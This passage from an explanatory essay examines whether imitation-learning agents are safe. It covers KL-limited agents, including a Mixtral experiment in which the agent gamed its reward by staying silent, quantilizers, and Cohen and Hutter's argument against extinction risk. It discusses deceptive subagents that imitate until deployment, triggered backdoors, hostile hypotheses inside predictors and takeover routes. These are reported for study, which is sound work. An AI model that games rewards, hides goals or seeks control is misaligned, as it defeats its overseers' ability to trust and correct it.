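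Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that fits the recordings and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that fits, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the stated reward. If the event never appears in the recordings, they cannot distinguish the two programs. When the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer programs have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so

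$$\text{total penalty for switching to the reward-seeking policy} \;\le\; \Delta\log 2$$

With 20 extra bits, the weight is about one in a million and the total penalty is at most 14, however many actions the agent takes after the switch. More demonstrations make simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The result is alarming only if the highest rewards come from harmful behaviour and the agent is capable enough to find it.

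Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote those replies and served as the imitation policy. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

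With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so silence avoided negative replies. The agent used much of its allowance at the start to establish this pattern. Continuing the pattern used very little more of it, because Mixtral then predicted more silence. With a limit of 10, the agent did this less consistently. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to the agent's 89% of the time with the higher limit and 85% with the lower one.

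A policy within 10 nats of the imitator can turn an event to which the imitator gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people the imitator learned from. In longer conversations with the same limit, silence was at least as frequent, so the total divergence matters more than the average per word.

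The experiment supports part of the argument, but it used one model and one crude reward, and real imitators differ from the idealised one in the proof. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead. A limit on divergence from that imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator, because the imitator very probably never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The agent still has to ask for help at times, and nobody yet knows how to build a faithful version of this imitator at the scale of a language model.

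### Sampling from the best imitated actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks by stated score the actions an imitator might take. It keeps the best fraction q, measured by the imitator's probabilities, and samples from that fraction.

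An action that makes the cut has its probability divided by q, and one that does not has a probability of zero. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that also handles ties at the boundary. In every case,

$$Q(a) \;\le\; \frac{P(a)}{q}$$

where P is the imitator's probability and Q is the quantilizer's. If the imitator takes an action with a probability of one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most

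$$\frac{0.000001}{0.01} = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. This holds even if the stated objective ranks that action above all others. The average harm is also at most 100 times the imitator's, whatever the harm is, provided it is never negative.

A limit on KL divergence restricts a single rare action much less than a quantilizer does. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's divergence from the imitator is at most log 100, or about 4.6. But another policy with the same divergence could take an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the imitator about 38% of the time.

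*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. It also raises the problem of where a trusted heap would come from. If the imitator learned from recordings, the bound applies to the imitator's probabilities and not the demonstrator's, so the difficulty with novel situations remains. A few thousand recordings are also too few to confirm that an action has a probability of one in a million.

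The bound weakens when the agent quantilizes each decision separately. Over the 1,200 decisions of a two-minute drive, a one-in-a-million danger at each step adds up to at most 0.12% for the imitator but 12% for the quantilizer. If an accident requires three rare actions in a row, its probability can rise by a factor of a million (100 × 100 × 100). Choosing once among whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the imitator then has to generate many complete plans.

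The further an agent goes beyond the demonstrator, the more it relies on the stated objective and the more exposed it is to that objective's errors. Suppose the stated scores of imitated actions follow a bell curve, and the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 are harmful actions with mistakenly high scores. The table shows what happens as q gets smaller, with the average score given in standard deviations above the imitator's average.

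| Fraction kept, q | Average stated score | Chance of a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the risk by ten but raises the score by less than the previous cut did. A developer who looked only at the stated score would still choose the last row. A cautious developer would stop earlier and give up some performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that this loss will be too large for limiting optimisation in this general way to be a worthwhile safety measure.

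## Whether an agent that imitates people is aligned with them

An agent is aligned with a person if it acts as that person intends. Copying people seems like a way to achieve this without writing down anyone's goals. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) claim that an agent should be aligned if it imitates aligned human behaviour "sufficiently well". Most of the disagreement about imitation and safety is over that condition.

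### What close copying guarantees

In the environment where the demonstrations were made, the claim follows almost from arithmetic. Suppose the demonstrator causes some harm with probability p per run, and the clone departs from what the demonstrator would have done in at most a share δ of runs. In all the other runs the two behave identically, so

$$P_{\text{clone}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; p + \delta$$

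If a worker pushing a trolley bumps into someone in one run in 1,000, and a robot departs from the worker's behaviour in at most 2% of runs, the robot bumps into someone in at most 2.1% of runs. The same reasoning limits every kind of harm, including those nobody thought to list, whereas a hand-written reward function gives no such guarantee. But the 2% must be measured over whole runs in which the robot acts for itself, because even a low error rate on the demonstrations can compound over a run.

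Suppose a delivery robot works in a building whose loading dock is at the north door. Staff record 500 runs in which they steer the robot from the mail room to the dock, and the clone then makes the same trip reliably. "Go north" and "go to the dock" both fit every recording, so even a year of watching the robot in this building might not show which rule its network had learned.

Then the owner moves the dock to the east side. A robot that learned to go to the dock turns east, but one that learned to go north drives to the old door and leaves its parcels in front of what is now a fire exit. It still avoids people and sets the parcels down gently, so it has lost none of its skill, but it was aligned with the staff only in the old layout. Robot models fail in a similar way when they repeat their recorded movements after two objects swap places.

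Recording in more buildings helps because it breaks up coincidences. Suppose there are 1,000 misleading cues, such as compass directions and floor colours, and each points to the dock in half of all buildings, independently of the others. After recordings from m buildings, the expected number of cues that still fit is

$$\frac{1000}{2^m}$$

which is about one after ten buildings and 0.001 after 20. However, some rules agree in every building where the staff have worked. "Take parcels to the dock" and "take parcels to wherever the courier collects them" differ only on a day when, say, the van is too tall for the dock and the driver waits in the street. The staff would walk out to the van. If no recording includes such a day, recordings from another hundred buildings will not teach the robot to do so.

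Inferring a person's goal instead of copying their actions does not guarantee alignment either, because several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Leike and colleagues note that an agent can identify the right one if the person is fully rational and the agent can design a sequence of tasks for them. Here, the agent would move the dock and watch where the staff go. Without any assumptions about the person's rationality, the agent cannot identify the right reward function. For example, a worker who always takes the long corridor may prefer it, or may not know about the short one.

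Telling an agent what to do is often easier than showing it. Leike and colleagues point out that asking for coffee at eight every morning takes much less effort than making it at eight for several days as a demonstration. But an instruction is useful only if it affects what the policy does, and instructions have little effect on many cloned robot policies.

### Copying people's faults

The bound also includes p, the harm the demonstrator does. If a third of the staff wedge the fire door open on their way out, a perfect clone wedges it open on a third of its trips. The clone is aligned with what the staff do, which may not be what their employer, or even the staff themselves, would want from a robot.

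A developer who keeps only the best demonstrations has fewer to train on, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes as a choice between a small set of excellent examples and a large set of poorer ones. Suppose that a clone trained on n recordings departs from its demonstrators in 20/n of its runs. If it is trained on 2,000 recordings from ordinary staff, who make a harmful mistake in 3% of runs, it will make one in at most 3% + 1%, or 4%, of its own. If it is trained on 200 recordings from careful staff, who make a harmful mistake in 0.5% of runs, the maximum is 0.5% + 10%, or 10.5%. The careful staff would have to record about 570 runs to bring that maximum down to 4%.

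Recordings also miss some good behaviour. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* observes that a move in the board game Go is easy to write down in a form an algorithm can use, while the relevant features of social and economic behaviour are harder to capture. For example, a log of the trolley's position would not show that the worker asked a guard for permission before using the side entrance.

### The caveats of Leike and colleagues

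Leike and colleagues attach four caveats to their claim. Imitation may need more expensive data, because experts have to supply the demonstrations, whereas non-experts can often judge results. Actions may also reveal little of the thinking behind them. For example, someone might solve a problem by noticing an analogy with another field, which a record of their actions would not show. The other two caveats are that an imitator may not cope with novel situations and can hardly outperform the people it copies.

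Leike and colleagues conclude that imitation is unlikely to compete with other ways of training agents in the long run. They still consider it a strong alternative to their own proposal of learning a reward function from people's feedback and training the agent on it. Imitators might serve as research assistants that help align more capable systems.

The caveat about hidden thinking is weaker than it was in 2018, because developers can now train language models on worked reasoning as well as answers. Leike and colleagues already discussed a version of this, in which a model copies how an expert breaks a question into parts. To estimate how many pineapples are in Denmark, the expert would ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. With six million people, one pineapple each and two weeks of storage, the answer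 is about 230,000. Such a model could outperform the expert if it ran faster or in many copies, while every step still resembled something the expert would do. The hope that the result is aligned then depends on the expert's reasoning being aligned with the user.

None of the four caveats predicts that an imitator would be dangerous. They mostly concern whether it would be good enough to use.

### The argument that imitators would not cause extinction

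Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider imitators far more advanced than today's and argue that they would probably not cause human extinction. *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025, more than a year after a preprint had appeared. The argument has four steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, they would very probably not accept human extinction.
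3. An imitator that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it will probably not do this.

People commit fraud and start wars, and the argument gives no reason to think that their imitators wouldn't. The argument also doesn't cover agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. Cohen and Hutter consider those agents a threat because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents without putting heavy burdens on imitators.

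Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, which Cohen and Hutter regard as a safe target. They therefore argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why training would miss that target so badly, and in a catastrophic direction. They restate and answer six such explanations.

### Whether optimal planning is easier to learn than human planning

People plan, and *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to the process behind their decisions, including the planning. It probably won't learn exactly the right process. A person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn a version without the limit. Such a planner could seek power or resources as a means to almost any goal.

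In the delivery example, a worker who finds the lift broken tries for ten minutes to deliver the parcel, then leaves it until the next day. A planner without that limit would keep looking for ways to deliver it, however disruptive.

Whether the learner would make this mistake depends on what the recordings contain. Suppose that leaving out the limit shortens the description of the planner by ten bits, and that the learner halves a model's starting weight for every extra bit. The learner then starts by favouring the unlimited planner by 1,024 to 1. Suppose the limited planner gives a worker's decision to give up a probability of 50%, and the unlimited one gives it 1%. Each time a worker gives up, the odds shift towards the limited planner by a factor of 50. After two such cases the limited planner leads by 2.4 to 1, and after three by 122 to 1. But if every recorded delivery succeeded within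 a few minutes, the odds would still be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the unlimited planner.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data. Human behaviour is full of half-hearted effort, and a theory that people plan like people in most contexts but optimally in a few would be cumbersome. A developer could not remove this evidence by keeping only optimal actions, because people generally cannot recognise them. Cohen and Hutter also think the objection confuses two kinds of competence. Agonising for hours over the wording of a paper is a thorough human effort, but it is nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper succeeds. If the correct explanation is only a small change away from the wrong one, an advanced learner will probably make that change.

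The reply is convincing for an imitator that learns from a broad record of human life, but weaker for one that learns from a narrow set of successful runs. Even so, a robot that has only carried parcels is unlikely to know enough to take over anything. The reply also leaves open the possibility that a network learns to plan in general before it learns the human limits on planning, and it would be unsafe to let it act during that interval.

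Krueger was not sure how serious the problem is. He conceded that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless and suggested that developers could choose a type of model that cannot easily represent planning.

### Whether a good imitator could have a different goal

A second objection adapts the deceptive alignment argument that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. Suppose training produces a network containing a subagent, a part that pursues its own goal. The subagent has learned that it is in training and that training changes any network that imitates badly. It therefore makes the network imitate people perfectly until the developer deploys the network, and then acts on its own goal. An honest imitator would have produced the same outputs throughout training, so testing on held-out recordings could not distinguish the two.

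Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concerned reinforcement learning. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any kind of training. However, the 2019 paper claims only that such a subagent might appear, not that it is more likely than an honest imitator.

They give two reasons to doubt that such a subagent would appear in an imitator. The subagent would need beliefs that do not help it predict people: that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that its outputs will change its own weights, and that later outputs will affect the outside world. A subagent that is useful for prediction can work as if the world ended when the prediction was complete.

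Cohen and Hutter's other reason concerns the weights. Some part of the deceptive network must work out what a person would do. During training, the subagent only approves this answer, so they expect training to replace it with a fixed "yes" and use its weights for something more useful. If the same weights both run the subagent and work out what a person would do, they still expect the subagent to decay, just as a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and music gradually gets worse at music if it then trains only on pictures.

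They do not consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network. A fixed "yes" and a "yes" that lasts only until deployment also give identical outputs in training, so the cloning loss by itself does not favour the fixed one. The subagent disappears only if something else competes for its weights or if training favours simpler networks. Fine-tuning can produce a network that misbehaves only after a trigger, as the experiments with insecure code showed, but the examples in those experiments taught the model to respond to the trigger. The experiments are therefore not evidence that a hidden goal would arise from examples of acceptable behaviour.

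### Hostile hypotheses inside a predictor

In 2016, Paul Christiano raised an objection about a predictor that considers a vast number of possible explanations for its data. Some of these explanations describe worlds with intelligent beings, who might guess that someone is running a predictor that simulates them. They could broadcast data that matches what the predictor has observed, wait until the predictor relies on that data, and then insert a few well-timed errors. If the predictor was imitating a person, those errors would become its actions, and the beings could choose them to bring about an AI that serves their interests. Christiano considers it possible, but not probable, that the argument is correct for the systems people will actually build.

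The predictor gives more weight to shorter explanations, so the dispute is about length. The beings would have to pick our world out of all the important and exploitable ones, and then pick the place in it where the data come from. Suppose these choices take L bits to describe, and describing beings who would make them takes B bits. Cohen and Hutter compare this with an explanation that leaves the beings out and says that the data come from an important and exploitable world chosen at random. If describing that set of worlds directly takes C bits, the relative weight of the two explanations is

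$$\frac{2^{-(B+L)}}{2^{-(C+L)}} = 2^{-(B-C)}$$

Both explanations need the L bits, so those cancel. If B is 20 bits more than C, the explanation involving the beings gets about a millionth of the weight of its rival. Cohen and Hutter argue that B is larger because the beings must be intelligent, want to run such an impractical scheme, and not mind that they could never check whether it worked. If B were smaller, they add, people should conclude that a similar demon has been feeding them their experiences.

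Nobody has measured B or C, and Cohen and Hutter report that they struggled to get clarity from Christiano on a related point. But a small weight on an explanation matters much less for a pure imitator than for an agent that also pursues a reward. An imitator that gives an explanation a weight of one in a million follows it about that often. Cohen and colleagues showed that a reward-seeking agent penalised for departing from the imitator can make such unlikely behaviour its usual behaviour while incurring only a limited penalty.

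### Three other arguments

The other three arguments each propose a different route from imitation to takeover:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the part of a predictor which decides what to think about might seize resources in order to predict better, and Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would more simply model its choices as affecting only the computation it belongs to.
- A 2022 story by Branwen suggests that a text model might come to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligence and continue it, but a human author could not write a takeover plan that worked in the real world, so an imitation of that author would not write one either.
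- Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that a simulation of human planning contains the ability to plan, to which Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only returns a plan for the goal it is given, and nothing in the imitator need carry that plan out.

### What people would do with vast power

When Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, one reader agreed with its conclusion but objected to its first step. The reader argued that no human has taken total control because nobody has been able to, which is little evidence of who would have wanted to, and that there are no data on what a person would do after suddenly acquiring such power. The reader expected imitators to be safe because they would be weak, but did not consider weakness a sound guarantee in the long run.

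Grilo replied that people have limited ambitions. Someone with $10 million has little reason to take large risks to get $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. People also tend to gain power gradually, and many imitators would limit one another's power. Even a person with total control would have little reason to want human extinction, since nobody would be left to admire them.

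The reader was also fairly confident about that last point, but called it an extrapolation. The two disagreed more sharply about ambition. The reader would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent, given the chance.

The objection mainly weakens the first premise, and Cohen and Hutter's argument also needs the second. An imitator could seize control, as some people might, without letting humanity die out. That would satisfy their conclusion, but few people would call the result aligned.

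Imitation offers some protection against an agent acquiring such power. An agent that starts with none would have to break into computers or deceive its operators to get it, and there is plenty of data on whether people in ordinary jobs do those things. A good imitator of an honest clerk would stay honest for as long as its situation resembled the clerk's. This protection disappears if a developer gives the agent control of something important, such as a power grid or a company's entire network.

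The number of copies also matters. If one person in 1,000 would abuse some position, a perfect imitator of people in general would abuse it in one case in 1,000, so about ten of 10,000 copies would do so. A company that hires 10,000 people faces the same odds, but it can use interviews to screen candidates.

Another reader pointed out that some people want mass death, including certain religious extremists and radical environmentalists, and that someone could train an agent to imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to build the most powerful models, given what those cost, and that calling for extinction is different from being willing to cause it. But this answer depends on who can afford to train or adapt a capable model. It also implies that the strength of Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on which people the agent imitates.

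### People keep learning

An agent trained to imitate people may not be able to keep learning as they do if its weights stay fixed after training. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, defines real continual learning as a process that chooses actions and permanently changes its own parameters, so that it gets more competent the longer it runs. His examples are AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning system for board games, and the human brain. An imitator with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effects of millions of such changes without changing its own parameters.

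He illustrates this with a language model that has never encountered linear algebra. Byrnes predicts that if someone put several textbooks on the subject into its prompt, it would still fail to solve problems that go beyond them. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many steps in sequence before it outputs a token. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, and he thinks the whole chain of concepts takes more steps than the network has. He thinks writing notes would not help, because the network has to interpret both the textbooks and its notes from scratch for the next token. A human student's brain, by contrast, would change over several weeks until the sentences made sense.

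In the comments on the post, one reader disagreed about the notes. Each token passes a result from the network's last layer back to its first, so a long answer can involve far more sequential steps than a single token allows. A model might learn to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly, although the reader thought this would probably take reinforcement learning and that current models are bad at it. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. It would be expensive but possible, since a developer could remove one subject from the training data and see how much a model learns about that subject from its prompt.

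If Byrnes is right, a pure imitator stays within the scope of Cohen and Hutter's argument but falls behind the people it copies on any job that takes months to master. Developers could instead let the agent keep learning from results, but then the argument no longer applies, because something other than imitation shapes the later behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot keeps learning from a score for parcels delivered per hour. Its demonstrators always stopped for people on the ramp, but stopping lowers the score, so enough practice could train the habit away.

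Earlier safety tests also lose their value. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts this kind of learning with looking up documents. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights.

A developer could make sure the added learning is still imitation by recording what people do in each new situation and training the agent on those recordings. The agent would then always learn after people did, which gives up much of the advantage of an agent that can learn for itself.

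### How much depends on imitating well

Cohen and Hutter's fourth step is that an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. The table lists three things this could mean and, for each, what a developer can test and what follows for safety.

| Meaning of "imitates well" | How a developer can test it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low average error on recordings | Compare predictions with held-out recordings | Little, since a car that brakes only for its dashboard light can pass |
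| Few departures over whole runs in the original environment | Let the agent act there many times | Acceptable behaviour there, to within the rate of departures |
| Behaviour like a person's in every situation the agent could reach | Only in the situations someone has thought to try | No extinction, if the people it imitates would not choose it |

The argument about extinction depends on the last of these. If no person has been in a situation, we have no record to compare with, so "what a person would do" is a guess.

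Tests are also poor at detecting rare departures from human behaviour. One departure per million decisions raises a policy's average loss by only about a millionth, which nobody would notice, but it amounts to about 1,000 departures in a billion decisions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a departure.

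Cohen and Hutter can reasonably answer that a stray mistake does not conquer the world. Suppose that a takeover requires 20 steps that no person would take, and the imitator takes each by mistake with a probability of 1%. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of all 20 is

$$0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

But if one cause produces all 20, the probability could be as high as 1%. An unlimited planner, a hidden goal and a hostile hypothesis could each be such a cause, so those objections matter more than the ordinary inaccuracy of imitators. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think each one unlikely, but their reasons are based on how learning should work rather than on measurements of trained networks. An imitator that asks for help when its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree would depend less on this reasoning, if anyone could build one at scale.

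The argument also doesn't cover most deployed systems. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all leading language models were reinforcement-learning agents trained with a penalty for diverging from a purely predictive model. At most, the argument applies to that predictive model before it is trained to earn a reward.
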